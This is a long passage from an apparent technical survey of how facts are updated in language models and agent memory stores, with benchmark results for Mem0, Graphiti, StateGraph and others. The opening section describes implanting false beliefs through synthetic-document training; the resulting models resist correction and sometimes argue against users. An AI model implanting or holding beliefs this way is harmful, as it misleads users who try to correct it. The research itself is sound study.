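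They compared this with prompting and direct weight edits. For prompting, they had a model write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) and used the most effective one. For the weight edits, they broke each description into single-sentence facts and stored them with AlphaEdit.

Slocum and colleagues tested generality with tasks that depended on a fact without mentioning it. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model might have to write code for a smart oven, explain a commercial bakery's safety rules, or estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, except on the most absurd facts. AlphaEdit often stored one aspect of a fact but didn't produce a coherent belief. The researchers had applied it to more than the single facts it was designed for, but a real change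 such as Ana's move also has many parts.

The documents may have had an advantage in these tests, because the descriptions behind them already contained some consequences of each fact. The model might have read that hotter ovens wear out sooner rather than inferred it. But varied documents led to better generalization than paraphrases of the same description, so repeating the right sentences doesn't fully explain the result.

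To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents usually held on to it and sometimes tried to convince their opponent. In a test on Qwen3 32B with six false facts, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning didn't consistently weaken the belief.

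Finally, they looked at internal representations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones by the model's internal vectors. A standard probe mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, both after prompting and after training on documents. A stricter probe searched for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true ones implanted in the same way. This test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The results for the document-trained model depended on how plausible each fact was:

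| Kind of false fact | Example | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Missed all of them |
| Event the training data could contradict | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Detected them |
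| Obvious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Detected them |

The probe's ability to detect a planted falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may respond to a quirk of the synthetic documents, such as their using more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do. But models also gave up the obvious falsehoods most easily in conversation. A model trained to believe in the altered law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, then correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

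Most real updates are plausible recent events, which are the easiest facts to implant, so this pattern is reassuring for someone who wants to update a model. But if an edit is mistaken, its robustness is a drawback, because the model may generate arguments against a user's correction.

Training on documents also causes its own interference. In early versions, the model brought up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions, so a model trained on Ana's move might mention San Francisco when she asked for a peanut-free recipe. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by putting the same tag at the start of every synthetic document, without training the model to produce the tag, and by mixing in the ordinary web pages.

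Their main tests measure how deeply the model adopts the new fact. Unlike tests of neighbouring facts, they don't check whether thousands of other facts remain intact. The method also requires writing and training on tens of thousands of documents, which may be worthwhile for a fact that affects all of a model's users, but hardly for one person's change of address.

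## Why correcting one record leaves others out of date

Assistants usually keep facts like a person's home city in a memory store, where correcting one record takes a single operation. But most stores don't then look for other records that were based on the old city.

### What an update does in each design

The simplest stores keep the text of every conversation and never change it. A search returns the passages that best match a question, either by shared words (the standard method is BM25) or by meaning. Ana's Sydney and San Francisco addresses both stay in the store, and the language model has to work out from the dates which one is current.

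Mem0 uses a language model to extract short facts from each conversation. According to Jung and colleagues, when a new fact conflicts with a stored one, the model decides whether to add, update or delete. This may depend on the version, since the default prompt they list for Mem0 has "additive" in its name. Orogat (2026) objects in *Is Agent Memory a Database?* that overwriting or deleting a fact destroys the evidence of how it changed.

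Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the memory system Zep, stores facts as dated links in a graph. When Ana moves from Sydney to San Francisco, Graphiti adds a link from Ana to San Francisco and puts an end date on the Sydney link instead of deleting it. Orogat considers this the strongest update mechanism in current systems, but it works on one link at a time. In Orogat's example, when a project's deadline moves, Zep marks the old deadline as no longer current but doesn't re-check the project's meetings or team assignments.

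A-MEM keeps notes and links related ones. File-based agents give the language model more control by letting it read and rewrite ordinary text files. Jung and colleagues built a minimal version called MD-flat, which keeps everything in one file. They also tested Karpathy Wiki, based on a design by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a model writes daily logs and later compiles them into articles by topic. An agent with Ana's file open could correct her city and her pharmacy in the same pass, but only if the model detects that the change of city affects the pharmacy.

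Orogat compared six groups of agent memory systems and found that only the group represented by Zep had a way to carry a change to related records, but the change stopped at a single link.

### Links made for searching

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish associative links, which join memories with related content, from provenance links, which connect a claim to the evidence for it. Associative links, like the arrows in a knowledge graph, don't record which memories depend on others. An associative link between Ana's pharmacy and her home city helps a search for one find the other, but the same kind of link could join Sydney to her mother, who lives there. If the assistant retired everything linked to Sydney, it would lose a correct record of her mother's address, and if it retired nothing, it would keep the outdated record of the Newtown pharmacy.

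Provenance links come closer to capturing the dependency but can still miss it. The record of Ana's nearest pharmacy may point to the conversation in which she mentioned the shop. That conversation hasn't changed. The record is out of date because it also depends on her address, which she may have given in a different conversation months earlier. Nguyen and colleagues point out that dates, too, can separate current facts from historical ones without ensuring that an update reaches everything it should.

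### A test built from known dependencies

To measure how often updates reach related facts, Jung and colleagues needed conversations in which they knew every dependency. For MEME, they drew two graphs by hand. One covers a user's personal life, with 39 items and 34 dependencies, and the other covers a software project, with 51 items and 27 dependencies. From these graphs, they generated 694 questions and 100 episodes of about 35,000 tokens each, most of which were unrelated conversation. They used invented names to keep the models from answering with knowledge stored in their weights.

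In these episodes, the user states the dependencies openly. One user bikes to work because they live in Zaravel Heights, and will switch to the subway if they move. Later the user moves, and the test asks how they get to work. Jung and colleagues call this task Cascade. In the Absence task, the user mentions that a fact would change after a move but not what it would change to, so the right answer is that it's uncertain. If v depends on p, the correct value after a change to p is:

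v* = φ(p*) if the user gave a rule φ, and "uncertain" otherwise

Here p* is the new value of p. For longer chains, the same calculation runs again from v* to whatever depends on it. As with deletions, a system gets credit only if it also answered correctly before the change.

All six systems used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, to manage the memory and to answer. In the table, exact recall means repeating a stated value word for word, and deletion means no longer reporting a fact the user asked to remove.

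| | Exact recall | Deletion | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| Search by meaning | 96% | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 67% | 21% | 3% | 0% |
| Graphiti | 3% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| MD-flat | 94% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Karpathy Wiki | 11% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Average | 62% | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 100% | 45% | 3% | 4% |

The systems missed almost every implied change, even when only one step separated it from the edit. Some could repeat a fact perfectly and still fail to update it. (Graphiti's 3% for exact recall has a simpler cause, which is that its instructions tell the model to paraphrase.)

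The last row shows that the stores aren't the only cause of the errors, because GPT-4.1 mini did no better on Cascade when it was given the whole conversation. When Jung and colleagues gave it only the relevant facts, it scored 74% on Cascade and 37% on Absence, so it could often apply a rule when it didn't have to find the facts itself. The standard prompt also required the model to reply with only the value, so it couldn't reason in writing.

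### Where the change gets lost

Jung and colleagues followed one software episode through all six systems. A change to the project meant that the answer to a later question should have gone from Hyunwoo Nam to James Lee, but every system answered Hyunwoo Nam. The reasons differed:

| System | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| BM25 | The search didn't return the passage about the change |
| Graphiti | The change ranked below the ten results that the search returns |
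| MD-flat | The model read the file but didn't pass on the entry about the change |
| Karpathy Wiki | The change was in a daily log, but the model answered from an article with the old value |
| Search by meaning, Mem0 | The search returned the change, but the model still gave the old answer |

The store had received the news in all of these failures. A larger check of the two raw-text systems, on 40 episodes, found the same mixture among questions that a system had answered correctly before the change and wrongly afterwards. The search returned the dependency rule every time. With 20 passages retrieved, it missed the change in 12 of 22 Cascade failures and found it in the other 10. In six of seven Absence failures, the model had both the rule and the change and still gave a definite answer. The change is probably harder to find than the rule because a question about someone's commute shares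 words with a rule about the commute, while a message about a new apartment may not mention commuting at all.

Failures at the answering stage were easier to repair. In a test on 20 episodes, a new prompt told the model to find the dependency rule, check whether its source had changed, and then give the current value. With search by meaning, scores rose from 3% to 34% on Cascade and from 0% to 41% on Absence. Mem0's scores improved to 12% and 37%. MD-flat stayed at zero on both tasks because the model can't reason from a change that the retrieval step leaves out. Jung and colleagues regard the prompt as a diagnostic tool rather than a practical fix because it tells the model how to solve the problem they are testing. Using it for every question cut BM25's exact recall from 100% to 55%.

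Several other remedies left Cascade scores close to zero. These included retrieving more passages, removing the unrelated conversation and using a stronger model to answer. An automatic prompt optimizer produced detailed instructions for MD-flat to record chains of dependencies. Averaged over five runs, these instructions raised its deletion score from 2% to 42%, but its Cascade and Absence scores stayed very low.

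### A stronger model with a plain file

One combination did much better, with Claude Opus 4.7 managing MD-flat's file and Claude Sonnet 4 answering the questions. When Jung and colleagues tested it in 20 episodes, Cascade rose from 0% to 32% and Absence from 7% to 59%.

Opus wrote each rule on its own line, labelled as a contingency. In one episode, the file recorded that if the user's health condition changed, they would give up alcohol and do yoga twice a week. When the user later reported that their tendinitis had healed, Opus applied both rules and wrote the new diet and exercise routine into the file. Later questions about them could then be answered directly from the file, without inference. When there was no rule for the new value, Opus removed the dependent facts and left a note to ask the user about them. Doyle's truth maintenance system did something similar, but Opus had to recognize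 the dependencies by reading.

The same model barely helped the other designs. It scored 3% on Cascade and 0% on Absence with Mem0, and 0% and 4% with Graphiti. Jung and colleagues attribute this to how the two systems store information. Mem0 breaks a conversation into separate facts and Graphiti breaks it into triples, which loses the conditional wording. A triple like (user, diet, no alcohol) has no place for "if my health condition changes", so when the user's health changes, Opus has no stored rule to apply.

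MD-flat with Opus cost about $4.54 per episode, about 70 times the $0.065 for GPT-4.1 mini. Opus also paraphrased as it reorganized the file, so exact recall fell from 95% to 60%, and accuracy in listing a fact's past values fell from 70% to 20%. For comparison, Sonnet 4 scored 60% on Cascade and 81% on Absence when given only the relevant facts. Jung and colleagues later repeated the test three times with a newer answering model and got 38% and 40%, so Opus's advantage seems real, but its size is uncertain with only 20 episodes.

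A high Absence score can also come from forgetting. GPT-5 scored 30% on Absence with MD-flat but 0% on Cascade, because it kept shortening the file. In one episode it replaced 4,440 characters with 236, which deleted the user's commute and 31 other entries. Having no information about the commute then counted as correct.

MEME is easier than real use in one respect, because its users explain what would change if they moved, which real users rarely do. Jung and colleagues rewrote 20 episodes without those explanations. The memory systems' scores were already too close to zero to drop noticeably, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only the relevant facts, fell from 59% to 19% on Absence.

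### Changes that contradict nothing

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that users never state directly. In its main example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message should affect the assistant's advice about getting to work, even though it doesn't refer to cycling or contradict the first.

The benchmark has 400 such cases, hidden in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In some, both messages are about the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities in a Portland apartment. In others, such as the broken leg, a change in one part of the user's life affects another. Each case has three questions. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. The second is worded as if it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third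 is an ordinary request, such as one for a weekly commuting plan, that the assistant can handle properly only by accounting for the change.

The table shows the scores for changes that affect a different part of the user's life, followed by the overall score for both kinds of change. All the memory systems ran on GPT-4o mini, including CUPMEM, which Chao and colleagues designed themselves.

| | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
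|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 14% | 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 2% | 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 0% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Zep | 3% | 1% | 3% | 6.0% |
| A-MEM | 8% | 0% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| CUPMEM | 89% | 75% | 43% | 68.0% |

Even Gemini, which had the whole history in its prompt, usually accepted a false assumption. This also happened in most cases where both messages concerned the same thing, although Gemini recognized 92% of those changes when asked directly. Recognizing that a fact is out of date is evidently easier than taking the change into account. Of the existing memory systems, only LightMem outperformed GPT-4o mini, which had the conversation in its prompt.

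Chao and colleagues found that when the message about the change arrived, LightMem included the old record among the three it retrieved for comparison in 60.5% of cases. But it marked only 3.3% of those old records as needing an update, so both versions stayed in the store. For direct questions, the search ranked the old record first 88% of the time and the new one first 5% of the time. This supports Wang and colleagues' argument in *PACMI* that better matching alone can't solve the problem.

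CUPMEM does this work when the new message arrives. It looks for old records about the same thing, adds records from other areas of the user's life that the change might affect, and uses a language model to choose whether to keep each one, replace it, mark it as stale or mark its current value as unknown. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68%. The result supports revising records early, but the system still failed most ordinary requests, and the result comes from the group that wrote the test.

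Some of the cases are open to dispute. A broken leg interrupts a cycling habit only until it heals, so the record of the habit isn't false, and the user may still want their bike maintained. In another case, a user accustomed to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. Chao and colleagues treat this as a change in climate that invalidates the user's recorded location. It could equally suggest that the user has moved or is on holiday, so a cautious assistant would ask before retiring the record.

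### Values that no record states

Sometimes the outdated value was never stored. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies answers that a system has to work out from several records. In its example, a fictional employee called Vera has three business trips planned, all abroad. The agent then reads that she has cancelled a hotel for one of them and booked another hotel in her home country. The number of foreign trips falls from three to two, though no message mentions that number.

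The benchmark has 1,503 questions about travel expenses, shopping and university degrees across ten scenarios. A logic program computes the right answer to each question and records every fact and rule behind it. Gao and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning mode off. This model is much newer than the ones the memory systems used in the other two benchmarks. It scored 96% when given only the relevant records and 80% when given the whole history. It scored between 30% and 48% with four memory systems, and 58% with BM25, a keyword search method.

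To find out why, they asked each memory system about the intermediate steps. In 61% to 85% of wrong answers, the system had failed to retrieve a fact that it could return when asked directly. For example, an assistant might return Ana's city and its time zone when asked for each, but retrieve neither when she asks whether she can take a call at nine. Asking for the facts separately and then combining them raised accuracy by up to 30 points, though the benchmark supplied the list of facts to ask for.

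Gao and colleagues also repeated 132 questions at five points as the history grew. The next table shows how many of the questions answered correctly before a change were also answered correctly afterwards. A change is stated if a new record contains the new answer, and unstated if the answer changes only because something it depends on has changed. The last column shows how often a system could return a rule when asked for it directly. The two raw-text methods return whole sessions by default instead of single events.

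| | Stated changes | Unstated changes | Rules returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 90% | 56% | 17% |
| Cognee | 80% | 44% | 84% |
| MemoryOS | 78% | 32% | 76% |
| LightMem | 80% | 26% | 8% |
| BM25, whole sessions | 75% | 61% | 92% |
| BM25, single events | 78% | 37% | – |
| Search by meaning, whole sessions | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Search by meaning, single events | 100% | 55% | – |

Together, the memory systems kept up with 82.4% of stated changes but only 41.1% of unstated ones. They preserved more than 90% of the answers that should have stayed the same. In weight-editing terms, they cause little interference but miss most implied changes. The figures for stated changes are less reliable because there were only 18 such changes, compared with 88 unstated ones.

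Mem0's 17% for rules is consistent with MEME, where Mem0 lost the conditional wording. Yet it handled unstated changes better than the other three memory systems, including two that returned most rules. A stored rule evidently helps little unless the system retrieves it together with the facts it applies to.

Gao and colleagues conclude that memory systems do worse than plain search (BM25), but part of the difference comes from how much text each one returns. BM25 lost most of its advantage on unstated changes when it returned single events. In a separate test on 400 questions, where every system could return up to 16,000 tokens, BM25 scored 78.75% and Mem0 77.25%, a difference of six questions. The comparison shows that the extra work memory systems do when writing a memory hasn't yet made them better at working out what else a change affects, but it doesn't show that extracting facts is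 worse than keeping the original text.

### Errors copied from past tasks

Agents also store records of how they carried out earlier tasks, so they can reuse what worked. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output. If the stored record contains a mistake, the agent is likely to repeat it and may then save the result as another example. The paper also found that such errors compound and worsen later performance, and that some tasks that seemed to go well make poor examples for later ones.

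An outdated fact can also persist in records of actions based on it. Suppose the assistant has booked Ana's weekly call for 9 a.m. Sydney time and saved each booking as a success. Correcting her time zone doesn't change those records. The next request looks like the earlier ones, so the assistant may copy the old time without checking the corrected time zone. Each booking was right when the assistant made it, so checking whether it succeeded at the time wouldn't reveal the problem.

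Xiong and colleagues suggest judging a stored experience by what happens when the agent reuses it. Later results show the quality of the experience without separate labeling, and the agent can remove examples that lead to failures. In Ana's case, the agent would learn of the problem this way only after she had missed a call.

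## Mapping dependencies between stored records

If a store recorded that Ana's nearest pharmacy depends on her address, correcting the address could lead the system straight to the pharmacy record. Truth maintenance systems work this way, but they need someone to supply the reasons for each belief, and people talking to an assistant rarely do. Without those reasons, a store can log dependencies as it writes each record or infer them later from the conversation.

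### Links logged at writing

When an agent reaches a conclusion, it usually has access to the reasons for it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Tether, a memory store that uses this fact and is designed for agents that publish software, models and datasets. These agents must verify each item before publishing it, and they can save work by remembering which items have already passed.

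In one test conversation, a library called grouse passes verification. It uses a model called aspen, whose signature relies on a security key called onyx. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key is no longer valid. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse. An ordinary memory store finds the record of grouse passing verification but nothing about onyx, so the agent publishes a library that would now fail verification.

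In Tether, the language model that records a result also lists the exact versions of the records it depends on. Before each request, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything upstream has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the result as unsettled and rechecks the item.

In the main test, an agent with an ordinary store of facts published 62% of the items whose failure lay upstream, compared with 0.3% for Tether. Tether also needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. But the users in this test stated each relation in the same message that asked for the check. A smaller test separated the two:

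| When the user stated the relation | True links recorded | Items with an upstream failure that the agent published |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the check | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% |

Nearly all of these errors came from gaps in the log. The agent published 40 of the 81 failing items for which Tether was missing a link between the item and the failure, compared with 1 of the 370 for which Tether had every link.

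Longer chains are more likely to have a gap. If each link is missing with probability p, a chain of d links is incomplete with probability 1 − (1 − p)^d. When p is 10%, this probability is 10% for one link and 27% for three.

### What a log leaves out

A log that is complete when the agent writes it can become incomplete later. Suppose the assistant keeps a list of Ana's important contacts, which she defines as anyone she has met at least three times in the past month. The list cites the meetings the assistant counted. If Ana cancels one of them, the system can tell that the list needs checking. But if she has a third meeting with someone who isn't on the list, that person should be added, even though none of the cited records has changed. A meeting can also pass out of the one-month window and make the list outdated without any record changing.

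Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MemShift*, using definitions of the same kind and a year of artificial emails, calendar entries and other records. A system that monitored only the cited records and their immediate groups, such as a message thread, missed 16.9% of the changed items after revisions to the underlying records and 32.4% after users changed some of their definitions. It detected all 222 changes that came directly from a new definition, but missed a later change to 54 of those items.

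Watching whole sources, such as the entire calendar, reduced the misses to 0.6% or less. But something in each source was always changing, so the system also re-derived more than 99% of the items that were still correct.

### How StateGraph infers links

*PACMI* avoids the problem of finding links because its test cases supply them, and Wang and colleagues leave finding them in ordinary text to future work. StateGraph, the system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, tries to do that. (Yiqi Wang is the lead author of all three papers, on Tether, PACMI and StateGraph.) Wang and colleagues describe a process that comes down to six steps:

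1. A language model turns each message into separate records. Each has its evidence, the time and conditions it applies to, and a status, which is current, stale, uncertain, historical or in need of recomputing. The agent can state only current records as facts.
2. The model compares a new message with existing records about the same thing and changes the status of any that the message updates or contradicts.
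3. The system looks for pairs of records that may be linked. It uses six clues: the records share a person, event or task; the agent inferred one from the other; a tool used one to produce the other; the agent committed to a plan because of one; both fall within the same limited period; or the text contains a phrase such as "because" or "so we can".
4. The model considers each pair in both directions and gives the link a type. "Depends on" means that one record's validity rests on the other, "derived from" that the agent inferred one from the other, and "affects action" that a pending action requires the record. Three more types, "supports", "updates" and "invalidates", connect records to their evidence and to newer versions.
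5. The model asks a counterfactual question about each possible dependency: if the premise were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same, would the other record still hold? The link is strict if the record would fail. It is weak if the premise contributes but the record would survive on other evidence or become undetermined. If the premise makes no difference, the grade is none and the system drops the link.
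6. When a premise fails, a program follows the links outward and revises the records it reaches.

Step 3 keeps the work manageable, because a store with 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs, far too many for a language model to check after every message. Step 5 separates dependence from similarity, which a search by meaning can't do.

For each record it reaches, StateGraph also looks for alternative support and then applies this rule:

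| Link | Alternative support | New status |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | Stale, or in need of recomputing |
| Strict | Found | Current, resting on the other support |
| Weak | None | Uncertain |
| Weak | Found | Current |

A change cascades only through strict links. A change that crosses a weak link makes the next record uncertain and stops there. If a pending action loses something it requires, the agent has to block the action or make a new plan.

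### The Friday flight, step by step

In the earlier Friday example, the agent has inferred from the user's free afternoon that a 3 p.m. review is possible, and is about to schedule it when the user mentions a flight.

StateGraph marks the user's availability record as stale because the flight contradicts it. The message doesn't mention the review, but the agent inferred from the user's availability that the review was feasible, which makes the two records a candidate pair. Nothing else in memory suggests that the review would still be feasible if the user weren't free, so the link is strict and the conclusion goes stale too. Scheduling the review required that conclusion, so StateGraph sends the plan back for revision instead of letting the agent confirm the meeting.

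Now suppose that, after the model graded the link, the user said that a colleague, Priya, could run the review alone at 3 p.m. on Friday. The link is still strict, because the user's availability was the only support then. When the flight comes up, StateGraph searches for alternative support and finds the statement about Priya. The review remains feasible, and the agent can schedule it without the user.

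If the agent had written a summary saying "review on Friday at 3" from the original conclusion, the summary wouldn't justify keeping the record, because it would depend on the same failed premise. StateGraph excludes this circular support, as Doyle's system did.

Other records about Friday need different treatment. A free afternoon may have made the user more likely to finish some slides by the evening, without being essential. Because that link is weak, the flight makes the record uncertain, and the agent should ask the user about it. The agenda of the review doesn't depend on the user's availability, even though both records concern the same meeting.

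### A benchmark of 50 cases

Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on their own benchmark, StateChangeBench. Its 50 cases vary in depth, the number of links between the contradicted record and the furthest record that should change. In one case, a parcel is addressed to 12 Elm Street. The agent has printed a label with that address, estimated a Thursday delivery from the label's route, and queued an email telling Lena when to expect the parcel. The address then changes to 88 Oak Avenue. The label, the estimate and the email should become stale, at depths of 1, 2 and 3, while a record of a gift note should stay current. StateGraph handled this case correctly.

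The main score, Impact-F1, counts only records that should change because of a link, not the one that the message contradicts directly:

Impact-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of records that the system correctly invalidated, FP the number that it should have left alone, and FN the number that it missed. If a system invalidated the label, the estimate and the gift note but missed the email, it would score 4 / (4 + 1 + 1), or 67%. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-v4-Flash as the language model:

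| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 or more | Overall | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 | 49.8 | 34,400 |
| Zep | 67.4 | 50.3 | 34.6 | 52.8 | 40,600 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 | 59.5 | 6,000 |
| CUPMEM | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 64.3 | 90,600 |
| CUPMEM with cascade revision | 79.2 | 70.4 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 104,000 |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 79.5 | 12,500 |

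StateGraph's lead over CUPMEM, which Wang and colleagues reimplemented for the comparison, grows from 6.9 points at depth 1 to 26 points at depth 3 or more. The lead at depth 1 means little because the 15 cases there have only one affected record each, so a difference of one or two records could explain it. The lead at depth 3 or more is more convincing, and it fits with CUPMEM's improvement when Wang and colleagues added cascade revision, which follows links from one record to the next.

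There are good reasons to be cautious about all of these figures. Wang and colleagues built the cases themselves, though the people writing them hadn't seen the method. Two annotators labelled part of the benchmark and agreed only moderately on the type of dependency, with a kappa of 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Wang and colleagues didn't record how large that part was or how many times they ran each system. They also ran no significance tests and left out the results on pending actions, which appear in 36 of the 50 cases, because their records were incomplete. They describe the findings as initial evidence.

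Another weakness is that the same model proposes links, grades them and looks for alternative support. If it wrongly assumes that the review can't happen without the user, it may repeat that mistake at every step.

StateGraph also found only 62.5% of the true links as candidates, so it couldn't verify the rest. Its final links had an F1 score of 61.7%. If the missing links were spread at random, it would find all three links of a three-step chain only about 24% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 75.1 at that depth. Many of the missing links may lead to records that should survive. Wang and colleagues point out that such links count towards the link score but not towards Impact-F1. StateGraph may also have reached some records by a shortcut, such as a direct link from the address to the email.

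These results can't show whether logging or inference finds more links in practice, because Tether's users stated every relation explicitly, while some of StateGraph's cases leave the dependency unstated. In the test with separate sessions, every link Tether logged was true, but it lost up to a third of the links it should have had. StateGraph can look for a link that nobody logged, but it can mistake a related record for a dependent one.

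### Why Mem0 scores 65% here and 3% on MEME

Mem0's scores of 65.1% at depth 1 in StateChangeBench and 3% on MEME's Cascade task are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. StateChangeBench requires a system to stop treating a dependent record as current, while Cascade also requires it to give the new value. For the user who planned to switch from cycling to the subway after a move, withdrawing the old commute would be enough for StateChangeBench, but MEME would require the answer "subway".

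The scoring and the models also differ. Jung and colleagues gave credit only if a system was right both before and after the change. Impact-F1 has no such condition and gives partial credit when a system finds some of the affected records. Jung and colleagues ran every system on GPT-4.1 mini, which is older than DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

These differences may not be the whole explanation. Mem0 scored 0% on MEME's Absence task, even though that task only requires a system to recognize that a fact is uncertain, which is closer to what StateChangeBench measures. The length of the history probably matters too. A model with the whole history in its prompt used about 6,000 tokens per case on StateChangeBench, while MEME's episodes run to about 35,000. On STALE, where histories reach 150,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues ran Mem0 with the same DeepSeek model, and it scored 10.3% at recognizing outdated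 facts.

*RECON* (Arya, 2026) is a benchmark that uses fictional criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. In one task, a system is told that a piece of evidence is invalid and must identify which conclusions fall and which survive on independent evidence. With partial credit allowed, four memory systems, including two versions of Mem0, scored between 0.49 and 0.71 on this task, while language models with the whole file in their prompt scored between 0.22 and 0.36. On a stricter measure covering all six of the benchmark's tasks, no system that had to read the files answered more than 22.4% of the questions correctly. Scores for "handling changes" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task and the scoring rule.

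### Invalidating too much or too little

A system that follows too many links retires records that are still good (over-invalidation), and one that follows too few leaves stale records in use (under-invalidation). Wang and colleagues show this trade-off by removing parts of StateGraph. The table gives over-invalidation as a share of the records that should have stayed current, and under-invalidation as a share of the affected records.

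| | Impact-F1 | Over-invalidation | Under-invalidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 79.5 | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| Without the counterfactual question | 65.9 | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| Without the check for alternative support | 68.2 | 21.0% | 10.0% |
| Marking every dependent record it reaches as stale | 62.8 | 25.0% | 9.5% |
| Without following links | 45.6 | 7.0% | 58.0% |
| Language model with the history but no graph | 46.7 | 29.0% | 42.0% |

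Following links does the most to prevent stale records from surviving, while the counterfactual question and the check for alternative support mainly protect good records. Marking every dependent record as stale would have caught hardly any more of the affected records, and would have lost a quarter of the records that should have stayed. It would still have missed 9.5% of the affected records, so most of StateGraph's remaining misses seem to come from changes or links it never found, rather than from keeping too many of the dependent records it did find.

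Whether false links or missing links are worse depends on what the agent can do next. In Wang and colleagues' tests of Tether, adding about 20% more links at random doubled the checks on unaffected items, from 0.15 to 0.30 per item, but did not increase the number of failing items the agent published. Removing 20% of the true links led the agent to publish 21.2% of the items with an upstream failure. When a quick check can show whether an item is still valid, it makes sense to invalidate too many items rather than too few.

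Withdrawing every earlier result whenever anything fails is wasteful. Wang and colleagues found that this was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. Their test conditions favoured this approach because the failures came late and close together. In everyday use, failures would keep occurring, and the agent would end up verifying almost everything.

An assistant has to ask Ana whether its records about her are still true, and she will soon tire of confirming facts that haven't changed. Some records are also dangerous to lose. Keeping the Newtown pharmacy too long would be a nuisance, but wrongly retiring the record of her peanut allergy could put her in hospital. A system could reasonably retire the pharmacy record on weak evidence and require strong evidence to retire the allergy record.

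Records can also have statuses between current and superseded. If a claim's evidence has changed, PACMI marks the claim as needing verification and keeps a historical record of any decision that used it. For a question about the present, PACMI adds 0.12 to the search score of a current record and 0.04 to that of a record that needs verification. It subtracts 0.10 from the score of a historical record and 0.22 from that of a superseded one. The old records remain available for questions about the past.

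There is little evidence for PACMI's approach. Removing propagation raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11 out of 300, which isn't a statistically significant increase. PACMI also sets a record's status by the type of link, without checking whether anything else supports the record, so it would mark the Newtown pharmacy as questionable even if Ana had asked to keep it. Its benchmark can't reveal this problem, because Wang and colleagues supply the links and the correct statuses follow directly from those links.

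People don't always agree on which records should be kept. When Arya had annotators check 200 of RECON's questions, they flagged 13.2% as ambiguous, mostly in the tasks about invalidated evidence and alternative timelines.

### A database that follows dependencies

Databases have linked records for decades. A foreign key ties a row in one table to a row in another, and a materialized view is a saved query result that the database can update when the underlying tables change. Someone has to define both kinds of dependency in advance, which is practical for payroll records but not for everything said in a year of conversation.

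Orogat and Mansour ask in their paper's title whether agent memory is a database, and answer that it is not one in the usual sense. Ordinary databases create, read, update and delete individual records, while the correctness of a memory depends on how the whole collection changes over time. The paper therefore proposes a new kind of data system, Governed Evolving Memory, in which a memory at time t has three explicit parts:

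M_t = (D_t, S_t, P_t)

D is the content, S is the set of links between its parts, and P is the set of rules for how it may change. Dependency consistency, one of the proposal's six conditions for a correct memory, requires the system to re-evaluate a record when an update occurs at the other end of a link that can carry changes. The system doesn't have to invalidate the record, which can survive if it has other support.

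Orogat and Mansour's prototype, MemState, groups facts into topics and joins them with two kinds of link. An extension link means that a change in one topic may require a change in the other, and an association link means only that the topics are related. For example, Ana's home city could have an extension link to her commute and an association link to her mother, who lives in Sydney. When Ana moves, a rule flags her commute for revision but not her mother's address. The system checks each proposed change against its rules before saving it.

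MemState shows that a developer could build such a system on an existing graph database. Orogat and Mansour report no benchmark results and leave a comparison with Mem0 and Zep to future work. Finding links also remains difficult. If MemState labelled the link between Ana's city and her commute as an association, an update to the city would never reach the commute, even if the database applied its rules correctly.

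Even a complete set of links wouldn't supply the new value of a dependent record. Xu and colleagues separate noticing a change from repairing the record:

accuracy on changed items = (1 − m) × r + m × a

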